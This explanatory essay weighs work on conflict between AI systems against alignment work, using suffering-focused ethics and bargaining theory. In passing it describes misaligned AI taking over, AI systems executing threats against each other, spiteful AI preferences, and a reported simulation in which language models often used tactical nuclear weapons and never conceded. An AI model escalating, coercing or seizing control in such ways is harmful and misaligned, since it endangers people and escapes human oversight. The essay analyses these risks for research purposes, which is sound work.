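# How views on worst-case outcomes change the value of reducing conflict between AI systems

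## What AI conflict is, and what it means to rank it against alignment

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Most longtermists who work on artificial intelligence put alignment first, which means making AI systems try to do what their human principals (the people or organisations they act for) intend. A smaller group gives equal or greater attention to AI conflict, which includes wars between powerful AI systems, threats that one system carries out against another, and other clashes that leave every party worse off than some available agreement would have. Both groups want the far future to go well, but they disagree about which problem an additional researcher should work on.

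80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) illustrates the majority view. The non-profit, which ranks global problems for people choosing a career, has put risks from AI at the top of its list since 2016. Its profile of the problem dealt mainly with AI that develops goals at odds with human interests, and misaligned, power-seeking AI still comes first on the current list. Its guide *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives an estimate of around 1,000 people working on alignment and control, compared with tens for many other risks. Headcounts are weak evidence of importance, since people may also choose alignment because it has jobs or because they think they can make progress on it.

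The minority view also has an organization behind it, the Center on Long-Term Risk. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the group's research is primarily about how to reduce conflict and promote cooperation where powerful AI systems interact. Its work overlaps somewhat with alignment, because it also studies how language models pick up malicious personas, which its researchers regard as an alignment failure.

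The two groups choose differently partly for moral reasons. The stated values of the Center on Long-Term Risk include the belief that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". In a 2021 overview of the center's work, Jesse Clifton called the prevention of catastrophic conflict "more clearly important by downside-focused lights" than on mainstream longtermist views. People with downside-focused values give priority in practice to making bad outcomes less likely, while people with upside-focused values give priority to making very good outcomes more likely. Clifton also made a factual claim, that catastrophic conflict between AI systems is more likely than many longtermists appreciate. Someone could accept either the moral claim or the factual one and reject the other, so it takes some work to find out how much of the disagreement comes from each.

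### Why both groups look at the same few decades

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides longtermism into a moral claim and a factual one. The moral claim is that future beings matter and may make up the large majority of those affected by present choices. The factual claim is that people alive today can predictably improve those beings' lives.

The factual claim is the less certain of the two. The effects of an action spread and compound over centuries, and perhaps nobody can tell whether the total will be good or bad. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. DiGiovanni's reply relies on lock-in, where the world enters a state that lasts for a very long time. If people can foresee which of several lasting states the world is about to enter, and can push it towards a better one, they don't need to forecast most of what happens in between. They still have to know which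 state is better, and DiGiovanni grants that this may be very hard.

Powerful AI could lead to lock-in because an AI system that pursues a goal has an incentive to keep that goal and to build successors that share it. A system strong enough to beat its rivals and to stop humans from changing it could set the direction of events for as long as it lasts. Worries about alignment and worries about conflict both start from this possibility, but they differ over whether the systems' goals or their interactions with one another matter more.

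### Conflict and threats

Alignment concerns an AI system and the people behind it, whereas conflict requires at least two parties whose goals differ. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier. A mixed-motive setting is one where the parties' goals are neither identical nor completely opposed. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which no party can gain unless another loses.

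Suppose that two AI systems, A and B, want the same 100 units of energy. If they fight, the war uses up 30 units and the winner takes the other 70. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 35 units on average. Both would do better with any peaceful split of the full 100 that gave each more than 35, such as 50 each. Every division of the full 100 lies on the frontier, but war falls short of it because it uses up 30 units that the two could have shared.

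Whether an outcome counts as conflict doesn't depend on whether it is fair. A split of 95 to 5 is also on the frontier, since B can gain only at A's expense. B would rather fight than accept 5 units, but if B did accept, the outcome would be bad for B but would not count as conflict.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word "conflict" more broadly than most people do. Their definition covers overfishing as well as lawsuits and wars. They describe an experiment in which Piatti and colleagues (2024) had 15 language models manage a shared resource: a fishing lake, a pasture, or an environment that industry was polluting. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. When the resource collapses, every agent does worse than it would have if all had followed a rule of restraint, so the outcome is off the frontier even though no agent attacked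 another.

The definition leaves out failures between agents that share one goal, which Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination. They demonstrated it with two driving models, one fine-tuned to pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, as American drivers do, and the other to pull to the left. Although both models had the same aim, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The dispute about priorities concerns events on a much larger scale, namely wars and threats between systems that control a large share of the world's resources.

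A threat is a commitment to do something the target regards as bad unless the target makes a concession. Suppose A and B hold 50 units each, and A commits to destroying 20 of B's units unless B hands over 10. Destroying them would also use up one of A's own units. If B concedes, A ends with 60 and B with 40. B has reason to resent this, but the two still hold 100 units between them, so the outcome is on the frontier. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, A ends with 49 and B with 30. This is an executed threat, one that the threatener carries out because the target did not concede. Both sides would have preferred the concession, so it is also a bargaining failure, in which the parties fail to reach an agreement that all of them would have preferred to the result.

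Even clever systems can end up at 49 and 30 if, as in one case Clifton describes, A has committed to always carrying out its threats and B has committed to never giving in.

In all these examples, A and B lose by their own standards, which leaves open whether anyone else should mind. Two misaligned systems might divide the galaxy peacefully and leave nothing for humans, which would be a disaster without conflict. Or they might wreck each other's machines over lifeless rocks that neither would have used for anything worthwhile. That would be conflict, but an outside observer could be indifferent to it. Calling something conflict therefore doesn't establish that it is morally bad, and to rank reducing conflict as a priority, one has to say what conflict would destroy or create that matters.

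### S-risks

Many people who worry about AI conflict are concerned about the suffering it could cause. An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering that is significant relative to all the future suffering one expects and could influence.

S-risks used to be defined in absolute terms, as risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, for instance more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. That definition would include a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants still get occasional headaches, because enough headaches add up to an astronomical amount of suffering. Researchers who used the term came to see two problems with this. The definition covered scenarios that nobody would treat as a practical priority, even people who care about suffering above everything else, which made s-risks in general seem not very important. It also suggested that its users wanted to prevent the whole utopia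 because of the headaches. They did not, but a number of readers had found the wording off-putting. The researchers therefore switched to a relative definition. It includes the words "could influence" because suffering beyond anyone's reach might dwarf the rest, and measuring against it would be pointless.

Under the new wording, whether a scenario counts as an s-risk depends on its probability and on how much other suffering one expects, so two people can agree on what a scenario involves and still disagree about whether it is an s-risk. For someone whose main aim is to reduce suffering, any s-risk that people can do something about is a priority more or less by definition. The claim that AI conflict is an s-risk is therefore a substantial forecast that needs evidence.

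DiGiovanni sorts s-risks into incidental ones, which are side effects of some other aim; agential ones, which an intelligent being causes on purpose; and natural ones, which no agent causes. Conflict between AI systems belongs with the agential kind, because the parties might create suffering as a tactic even if none of them wants it for its own sake. Many s-risks involve no conflict. For example, a single unopposed AI could run vast simulations because they are useful to it, even though their inhabitants suffer. A war that destroys machines but leaves no one in pain is one of many conflicts that involve no s-risk.

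### Comparing importance

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, explains in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that the usual way to choose between causes is to look for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can do the most good there. We compare conflict and alignment only on size, and assume throughout that the two kinds of work are equally difficult and equally well funded. The assumption about funding is false (the Center on Long-Term Risk was looking for $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, while about a thousand people work on alignment). We make it anyway to separate the question of importance from the question of where an extra dollar would do the most good.

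The size of a risk has two factors. One is the probability of the bad outcome. The other is the difference in value between that outcome and whatever would happen in its place:

importance = probability × (value of what would replace the outcome − value of the outcome)

If a year of work removes, for example, a thousandth of a risk, its expected benefit is a thousandth of that risk's importance. If AI conflict and alignment are equally difficult and equally well funded, a year of work removes the same fraction of either risk, so it does more good on whichever problem is more important.

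Two people who agree on every forecast about AI can still rank alignment and conflict differently, because they weigh bad outcomes differently against good ones. Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 20% chance that a misaligned AI takes over and leaves a future with nothing good or bad in it, when successful alignment would have brought 100 units of good. Both also think there is a 2% chance that AI systems carry out threats that create 100 units of bad, when peace would have left an empty future worth nothing. (These numbers are invented, not estimates.) Ana thinks one unit of good is enough to outweigh one unit of bad. For her, the expected loss is 0.20 × 100 = 20 from misalignment and 0.02 × 100 = 2 from conflict, so she considers alignment ten times as important. Ben thinks it takes 50 units of good to outweigh one unit of bad. His expected loss from misalignment is also 20, but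 from conflict it is 0.02 × 50 × 100 = 100, so he puts conflict first.

A different forecast could also reverse Ben's ranking. If he thought the chance of conflict was 0.2% instead of 2%, his figure would fall to 10, and he would rank the two causes in the same order as Ana.

The difference in value depends on moral views, but also on forecasts of how much suffering the conflict would cause and what would happen without it. Suppose peace would bring the flourishing future, with its 100 units of good, instead of an empty one. Ana's figure for conflict would double from 2 to 4. Ben's would rise only from 100 to 102, because nearly all of what he wants to avoid is the suffering itself. The more weight a person puts on bad outcomes, the less their figure depends on how good the peaceful future would be.

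The two risks can also overlap. A war between two misaligned systems is both a failure of alignment and a conflict, and work on alignment might have prevented it. People disagree about how far alignment would prevent conflict in general. Anyone who fills in the formula has to consider which outcomes each kind of work would change and avoid counting the same catastrophe twice.

People who write about how to prevent AI conflict have mostly taken the stakes as given. In an overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton lists ways in which intelligent agents can end up fighting, notes that "some very smart people disagree" about how likely this is, and then assumes that the chance is high enough to concern longtermists. That is a reasonable way to begin a piece about research plans, but it means there isn't much argument for the probability of conflict, which is one of the two numbers in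 the formula. Ana has more reason than Ben to ask for that argument, because for her conflict starts out a factor of ten behind.

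## Which moral views give priority to the worst outcomes

Ben, who needs 50 units of good to make up for one unit of bad, could have reached his ranking from several different moral views. He might give suffering extra weight, think that creating happy people adds nothing of value, or care most about whoever is worst off. People with these views tend to be downside-focused.

Lukas Gloor, a researcher who writes about suffering risks, set out the distinction between downside-focused and upside-focused views in 2018 and updated his account in 2021. The distinction concerns what a person should work on given what we know about the world, so her values alone don't determine which view she holds. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally should still be downside-focused if she thinks that terrible futures are likely, or that good futures are so fragile that almost any mistake would spoil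 them. Someone who gives suffering a little extra weight may still be upside-focused because she expects that people can do far more by creating good than by preventing bad.

The classification is hard to apply when people don't know whether the long-term future will be good or bad on balance. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we seem to be largely or even completely ignorant of this. If so, many people who treat happiness and suffering alike can't be sure which group they belong to. Forecasts matter much less to someone who cares only about suffering, or who thinks the survival of conscious life matters more than how well that life goes.

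### Views that lead to a downside focus

The most extreme of these views is negative utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering. *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, a 2013 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, is the best-known critique. Ord separates an absolute version, on which only suffering counts, from a lexical version, on which happiness counts too but no amount of it can outweigh any amount of suffering. To test the lexical version, he imagines a utopia in which someone pricks a thumb on a rose thorn. The pain is tiny, and the smell of the rose already makes up for it. But a lexical negative utilitarian would have to reduce everyone in the utopia to a life of muzak and potatoes if that were the only way to prevent the prick.

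A more moderate view is that happiness can outweigh mild suffering, such as a pinprick, but not suffering above some threshold, such as torture. Ord argues against this by imagining a series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times worse than the next, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. Since some amount of happiness outweighs the pinprick, some much larger amount should outweigh the agony. To reject this argument, a defender of the threshold has to say that one barely noticeable step or one more pinprick makes a pain infinitely worse, or that extra happiness eventually stops adding up. Ord finds all of these claims hard to believe but grants that someone might accept one of them.

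Ord also wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) objected that Ord's essay makes strong claims without caveats and without citing publications that challenge them. Magnus Vinding's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022) cites several academics who have endorsed the view or something close to it, and many more who are not utilitarians but think suffering matters more than happiness.

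**A finite weight on suffering.** Someone can hold that happiness can outweigh suffering, but only in much larger amounts. The weight w is the number of units of good needed to outweigh one unit of bad. Gloor guesses that a view is clearly downside-focused when it makes preventing extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. He thinks that with lower weights, whether a view is downside-focused often depends on the details, so it is unclear whether Ben's view, with a weight of 50, qualifies.

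Ord imagines a world where everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 units of happiness. The units measure how much an experience adds to or takes from a person's own well-being, so the trade leaves everyone better off. But someone with a w of 10 counts the suffering as 50, more than the 10 units of happiness, and must therefore call the trade wrong. Ord considers this the main argument against every form of negative utilitarianism.

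He adds that without such a measure it is unclear what "one unit" of suffering and "one unit" of happiness could mean. Benthamite, who makes videos about ethics, suggests a physical measure. Build the happiest brain possible from a given number of particles, and the most miserable brain from the same number, and call each of these one unit. On this scale the cost ratio, which compares the resources needed to produce bad and good, is 1 by definition. The suggestion also gives a way around Ord's trade. Perhaps a unit of the worst suffering harms a person ten times as much as a unit of the best happiness benefits her, in which case she wouldn't want the trade either. By Ord's definitions she could then be a classical utilitarian, someone who weighs gains and losses in well-being equally, who thinks the worst suffering is much worse than the best happiness is good, though the label makes little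 difference to choosing what to work on.

DiGiovanni describes **the Asymmetry** as the view that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a life with more good than suffering is at best neutral. Suppose a settler on a new planet can create 99 happy people and one miserable person. If the happy lives add no value, they can't make up for the miserable one, and the settler should leave the planet empty.

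The Asymmetry matches a common intuition about having children, but it is hard to state consistently. If creating a happy person and creating a very happy person are each exactly as good as creating nobody, they should be equally good, but most people would say that creating the very happy person is better. The Asymmetry also concerns only new lives. Someone who accepts it can value happiness for people who already exist, and she might be upside-focused if she thinks they could live happily for an extremely long time.

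**Tranquilism.** In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) draws on Buddhist and Epicurean ideas to propose that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if she has no craving to change it. Suppose someone is lying half-asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning, with nothing bothering her. She learns that the most intense pleasure of her life is a minute's walk away through the cold, and that after two hours of it she would go back to sleep and forget everything. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is good in itself, has a reason to get her out of bed, while a tranquilist thinks it is perfectly fine for her to stay there as long as she is content.

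By the same reasoning, an empty galaxy is no worse than a galaxy of blissful people, as far as experiences go. Gloor intends tranquilism only as an account of the value of experiences, and it allows that other things may matter too, such as people achieving their goals.

**Antifrustrationism.** Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, similarly argues that having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. On this view, someone who longs to climb a mountain and does is as well off in this respect as someone who never thinks about mountains, and someone who longs to climb it and never can is worse off than both. Creating a new preference can therefore do harm but never good, and since almost everyone has some frustrated preferences, creating even a very fortunate person is slightly bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers Arrhenius,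 Ryberg, Danielsson and Holtug the most interesting of the view's published critics.

**Prioritarianism.** Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Ord distinguishes them from negative utilitarians with a choice between sparing a very happy and fortunate person some minor suffering and giving a little happiness to someone whose life is wretched. A negative utilitarian would spare the fortunate person, while a prioritarian would help the wretched one. Ord suspects that many people attracted to negative utilitarianism really want to give priority to the worst off.

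Prioritarians can still value creating happy people. But Gloor expects most prioritarians to be downside-focused in practice, because they give especially high priority to lives that are worse than nothing, and the future could contain enormous numbers of such lives.

### Where each camp sees the largest gap

Gloor compares the two camps using four possible futures that all last equally long. In "business as usual", life continues on Earth as it is now, with poverty, disease and factory farms, and nobody settles space. In "astronomical suffering", civilization spreads through space and fills it with minds that have little or no happiness; 90% of them suffer at medium intensity and 10% suffer severely or unbearably. In "small paradise", there is no suffering and civilization stays on Earth. In "astronomical paradise", a world without suffering spreads across as many galaxies as possible. Gloor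 doesn't think business as usual or small paradise would be likely to last, but they are useful for comparison.

The table illustrates the ranking with invented amounts of good and bad in the four futures. These numbers greatly understate the difference in scale between one planet and many galaxies. The table also includes a fifth future that Gloor discusses, a "flawed paradise" in which most lives are happy but 1% are constantly miserable.

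| Future | Good | Bad | Value if w = 1 | Value if w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | 0 | 200 | −200 | −20,000 |
| Business as usual | 1 | 1 | 0 | −99 |
| Small paradise | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Flawed paradise | 990 | 10 | 980 | −10 |
| Astronomical paradise | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For Ana, whose w is 1, the largest gap is the 995 between the small paradise and the astronomical one. Compared with the astronomical paradise, a perfect Earth seems to her barely better than the present one. For a person with a w of 100, the largest gap by far is the 19,901 between astronomical suffering and business as usual. That person still thinks the astronomical paradise is much better than the small one, so someone can give priority to avoiding the worst outcome without being indifferent to happiness.

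With these numbers, anyone whose w is above about 5 is downside-focused. This threshold depends on the factual assumption that the astronomical paradise contains five times as much good as the astronomical suffering contains bad. If the two were equally intense, the threshold would fall to about 1.

The camps disagree most clearly about the flawed paradise. Ana ranks it almost level with the perfect version. Gloor expects a weakly downside-focused person to place it near business as usual, as the w of 100 does here, and a strongly downside-focused person to place it much of the way towards astronomical suffering. In this future 99% of people are doing very well, so the disagreement can't be explained by one side being unable to imagine a good outcome.

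Gloor also gives an example in which 10% of possible futures are business as usual and another 10% are astronomical suffering. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise without suffering. Another would lower the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point, replacing it with business as usual. The second project prevents far more suffering. In the table's units, the first removes 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 units of expected bad, and the second removes 0.01 × 199 = 1.99.

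The example shows why someone who wants to reduce suffering shouldn't spend her time perfecting an already tolerable world. Ana, who also counts the good, would make the same choice, because she values the first project at 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 and the second at 0.01 × 200 = 2. They disagree only when the alternative is an astronomical paradise. Ana would gain 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 by moving one percentage point of probability from business as usual to that paradise, five times what she would gain by averting a percentage point of astronomical suffering. The person with a w of 100 would gain about 11 from the paradise and about 199 from averting the suffering.

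Probabilities could change this again. Gloor personally estimates that a realistic astronomical paradise, one with some suffering but close to the maximum of happiness, is about 40 times less likely than the whole range of futures in which space colonization leads to much less happiness. His own intuition was nearer to 100 times, but he adjusted it to allow for other people's optimism. He thinks competitive pressures are hard to overcome and there are many more ways for the future to fall short than to go right. He said he might raise the chance of a utopia, given space colonization, to as much as 10% if, for instance, many countries banned factory farming within a couple of decades.

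Gloor thinks outcomes as bad as astronomical suffering are also very rare and that most futures would mix happiness and suffering, so the figure of 40 doesn't mean that terrible futures are 40 times as likely as wonderful ones. Even at his odds, a 1 in 41 chance of the 1,000 units in the table is worth about 24 units to Ana. Astronomical suffering would need a probability of about 12% to matter as much to her. His odds may also be too low, because a future civilization would try to bring about very good outcomes, whereas very bad ones mostly require things to go wrong in particular ways.

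### Do these views welcome extinction?

On the table's scale, an empty future would have a value of zero, and the person with a w of 100 gives the flawed paradise −10. She would therefore prefer an empty universe to a galaxy where 99% of people are happy and 1% are in misery. Many people would take that as proof that something is wrong with her values.

Philosophers usually raise the problem in a more violent form. If the only aim is to minimize suffering, then someone who could painlessly kill everyone ought to do it. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) traces this objection to Ingemar Hedenius, who published it in Swedish in 1955 as a problem for his own view, and to R. N. Smart, who published it in English in 1958. Ord adds that if human lives are bad on average, as many negative utilitarians believe, then other things being equal it is good when people die, and the best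 health system is typically the one that saves the fewest lives.

Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, have the same problem. Suppose that the future on Earth would contain 100 units of good and 20 of bad, a net total of 80. Someone could kill everyone and replace them with new beings whose future would contain 200 units of good and 100 of bad, a net total of 100. A traditional utilitarian should do this, but a negative utilitarian should refuse because it would raise suffering from 20 units to 100. Knutsson thinks killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to make room for more happiness, since we already accept some killing that prevents worse harm.

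Knutsson leaves open whether killing everyone would ever be the best way to reduce suffering in practice. Several considerations suggest it wouldn't. People who want to reduce suffering have strong tactical reasons to compromise with everyone else. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left to help them, and if all life on Earth died, beings that suffer might evolve again. Advanced AI is one of the more feasible ways to cause human extinction, and it might go on to fill space with far more sentient beings than it killed. But extinction would stop humans from spreading suffering through space. Knutsson also finds reasons for and against killing everyone under traditional utilitarianism, and thinks it is not obvious that this theory is less likely to recommend it than a view focused on reducing suffering.

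This is a good answer to a traditional utilitarian, but not to someone who thinks mass murder is wrong whatever its effect on total happiness and suffering. That person needs Vinding's answer in the Center for Reducing Suffering critique, which is that someone can believe suffering matters more than happiness and also hold values that forbid destroying the world. The objection is aimed at people whose only value is minimizing suffering, but many people who give priority to suffering also believe in rights or a duty not to kill.

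Gloor has a similar view. He thinks morality includes both caring for others and respecting what they want to do with their lives. In his view, someone can be downside-focused about caring for others, but respecting what others want rules out working towards extinction. He also argues that people with different values do better by cooperating than by obstructing one another, and that downside-focused people should not increase extinction risks.

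These replies address the violence better than the preference behind it. Gloor accepts that preventing extinction from pandemics or nuclear war looks unpromising on downside-focused views and may even be harmful, because a surviving civilization might later spread suffering through space. He guesses that 80–93% of such catastrophes would only delay that expansion. AI is an exception because a misaligned system might colonize space itself, and he considers alignment work probably positive on these views. A strongly downside-focused person may therefore support efforts against other extinction risks mainly out of respect for other people's wishes. That position is uncomfortable, but it doesn't undermine their concern about AI conflict, because preventing a war or stopping a threat from being carried out doesn't require anyone to prefer an empty universe.

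### Whether more bad fits into a dystopia than good into a utopia

In 2023 Gloor gave another reason for worrying about the worst outcomes that might appeal to people who don't put extra weight on suffering. Many people think a good life requires freedom, autonomy and some contact with reality. The opposites of these things are easier to create and to combine. A dystopia could consist of isolated minds repeating the same moment of agony with no choices, and the repetition would not make it less terrible. Many people would consider it a poor utopia if the minds repeated the same moment of bliss. Much of a good future's resources might have to go to variety and room for choice, while nearly all of a bad future's resources could go to creating suffering.

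Gloor presents this as an intuition that there is at least some asymmetry. Whether the intuition is right depends on what makes a future good. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, can consider the repeated bliss as good as the repeated agony is bad.

She can also question the common impression that suffering is by nature more intense than happiness. Animals that could give themselves unlimited pleasure would have neglected food and mates, so natural selection worked strongly against that ability. It worked less strongly against the ability to torture themselves, which animals had no wish to do. If that explains why extreme bliss is so rare and hard to sustain, engineered minds might be capable of much more of it. Others expect the difference to remain, because they think that no happiness, however intense, has the moral urgency of extreme suffering. There is little evidence,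 because nobody has experienced either extreme.

DiGiovanni makes the related point that a utopia needs many desirable conditions to hold at once, whereas a massive increase in suffering is a relatively simple condition. If a utopia depended on ten independent things going right, each with a 90% chance, the chance of a utopia would be only about 35%. DiGiovanni offers this as a reason why preventing mass suffering may be easier than securing a utopia, so it doesn't affect a comparison that assumes the two are equally difficult. It does suggest that utopias are less likely than people hope. But it is weaker evidence that the worst outcomes are more likely, because most futures that miss utopia by one or two conditions would be disappointing rather than horrific.

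Optimists can also point out that many people want to build a good future and hardly anyone wants mass suffering for its own sake. This is more reassuring about accidental suffering than about threats, because an agent that makes a threat has a reason to find out what its target considers worst and to be ready to bring it about.

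## How wars between AI systems could destroy value

If two AI systems can predict roughly how a war between them would end, they could agree on that result in advance and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Anyone who expects very capable systems to go to war has to explain why they wouldn't make that deal.

Political scientists face the same puzzle about states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagined two players who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $30 to each player on average, so to explain war, one has to show what stops them from agreeing on a split that gives both of them more than that.

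Fearon found two explanations convincing for why rational parties fight. Each side may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or the parties may be unable to make binding promises. He thought a third explanation, that some stakes can't be divided, was logically sound but less persuasive. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies this theory to artificial general intelligences (AGIs) and adds clashing commitments and preferences that make conflict attractive as two more causes.

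### War from private information

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are competing for 100 units of energy, and each would lose 20 units by fighting a war. B would have a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. B knows which it is, while A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is strong. A makes one final offer, and B accepts if the offer is at least as good as fighting.

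A strong B can expect 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 units from war, and a weak B can expect 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. A therefore has two sensible offers.

| A's offer to B | If B is weak (75%) | If B is strong (25%) | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Peace, A keeps 50 | Peace, A keeps 50 | 50 |
| 10 | Peace, A keeps 90 | War, A can expect 10 | 70 |

A does better by offering 10, even though this brings a 25% chance of war. A war would destroy 40 of the 100 units and leave A with 10 and B with 50 on average, so both would have done better with 30 for A and 70 for B. War can happen here without either side making a mistake. But ignorance doesn't always lead to war. If A had thought B more likely to be strong than weak, it would have made the larger offer and avoided war.

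B can't solve the problem by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would make the same announcement to get 50 units instead of 10. B needs proof, which AI systems may be better at providing than governments are. Clifton suggests that an AI could give its rival a copy of itself to inspect. Once strong systems can prove their strength, any system that doesn't do so starts to look weak, which puts pressure on all of them to disclose.

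An inspection might also reveal a weak point that the rival could use to win. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that disclose information only if the other side commits to a particular agreement. In theory, such agents always have a way to avoid wasteful conflict, but in practice the rival would also have to know that the copy is genuine and not a fake built to look strong.

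### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two systems that know everything about each other could still fight if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose A and B both want the same 100 units of energy, which will still be there next year, and each would lose 20 units by fighting. A would win a war today 80% of the time, but B is growing so quickly that next year it would win 90% of the time. If A attacks now, it can expect 60 units. If it waits, B can insist on at least 70 next year, which leaves A with at most 30. B would promise A 65 units permanently, since B can expect nothing from a war today. But next year B will have no reason to keep the promise, so A attacks.

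An AI system that improves quickly could give its rivals this reason to strike early. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes the argument about states racing to build superintelligence. It claims that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state builds it.

AI systems might have a remedy that states lack. A and B could jointly build a successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty, and hand their resources over to it. Because of that goal, the successor would keep to the terms even after the balance of power had shifted. But A and B would have to finish building it before either decided to attack.

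Stakes that can't be divided cause trouble for a similar reason. Parties can usually get around the problem with side payments or lotteries, and Fearon mentions that Mafia dons have allocated construction contracts by lot. In Clifton's example, two countries that want the same holy site could draw lots for it, but the loser would have as much reason to fight as before unless something bound it to accept the result. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem, not a separate cause of war. Energy and matter are easy to divide, so indivisibility probably matters most for AI systems whose goals rule out sharing, such as a system that wants some kind of object or practice not to exist anywhere in the universe.

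### Commitments that clash

The ability to make binding commitments can itself lead to war. Suppose A and B could safely settle for 50 units each, but either can first bind itself to fight unless it gets 60. War is worth 30 to each, as in Fearon's example. If A thinks B is 80% likely to give way and accept 40, A expects 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 units from binding itself, more than the 50 it would get by settling. If B reasons the same way, both bind themselves to demand 60, and they fight.

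Better proof doesn't prevent this if both systems commit before they learn what the other has done. Clifton suggests that they could make their commitments conditional, so that incompatible commitments would lead to more bargaining instead of war. They would still have to choose compatible procedures for that bargaining, but this might be easier than agreeing on how to divide resources.

### Spite and fanaticism

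So far A and B have cared only about their own share. A spiteful system also values its rival's losses, which leaves less room for a deal. Suppose A and B each value a unit lost by the other as much as half a unit gained for themselves. Each then needs at least 43 units to prefer peace, instead of 30. If each values the other's losses as much as its own gains, an even split is the only deal that neither considers worse than war, and both are indifferent between that split and war.

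Developers could create spiteful systems by accident. A developer who selects whichever system performs best relative to its opponents rewards it for harming them as well as for doing well itself. Clifton compares this to the pressures that may have caused spite to evolve. A system that cared only about the difference between its score and its opponent's would see war as no worse than an even split.

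Humans could also pass on such preferences to AI systems that faithfully serve them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum, describes fanatics as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. It argues that they worsen most causes of war. Fanatics may treat compromise as betrayal, which makes a divisible stake indivisible, and their hatred of outsiders has the same effect as spite. They also tend to overestimate their chances of winning. In Fearon's game, two players certain of victory would each value war at $80, so no split of the $100 could satisfy both.

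The essay counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, although its authors say many of their classifications are uncertain. They also surveyed 1,084 people in six countries about punishment. Some respondents agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Those who gave all three answers made up 11–14% of respondents in the US, the UK and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

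Building a hell is much harder than answering a survey question, and many of these people might recoil from the reality. According to the essay, fanatical ideologies control only a small fraction of the world's economy, and fanatics have trouble building broad coalitions. A good AI adviser might also correct a fanatic's overconfidence, but it would have less effect on the hatred, because wanting an enemy to suffer isn't a factual error.

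### Which causes could outlast greater intelligence

Clifton gives three reasons to doubt the view that superintelligent systems would never fight because they could prove their strength and bind themselves to agreements. Early systems may be opaque to one another, and a system that stops to build a more transparent successor could fall behind a rival that doesn't. Systems may also be able to start a destructive war before they can design a trustworthy successor or examine another system's inner workings. Lastly, some information may be too complex to disclose at any level of intelligence, for instance if the only way to learn how willing a distant civilization is to fight is to run a simulation of it that takes a lot of computing power.

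The first two problems are temporary, but they would occur in the period when lock-in is most likely. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that developers can't safely leave preventing conflict to the AI systems, and are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted systems that will succeed them. The limits on disclosure could last much longer, but they may matter less, since a rough estimate is often enough for a deal. In the example above, A only needed to know whether B was strong or weak.

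Greater intelligence doesn't remove spite, and it only partly helps with clashing commitments, because systems may still have to commit before they know what others have done. Partial progress could even do harm, because, as Clifton points out, systems may make threats more often if commitments become more credible.

All of these causes require at least two systems of comparable power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask in *The Polarity Problem* whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. If only one does, wars between AI systems are no longer a concern, though it may bring other problems.

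### How language models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how current models handle conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action had changed knew it was an accident.

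Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

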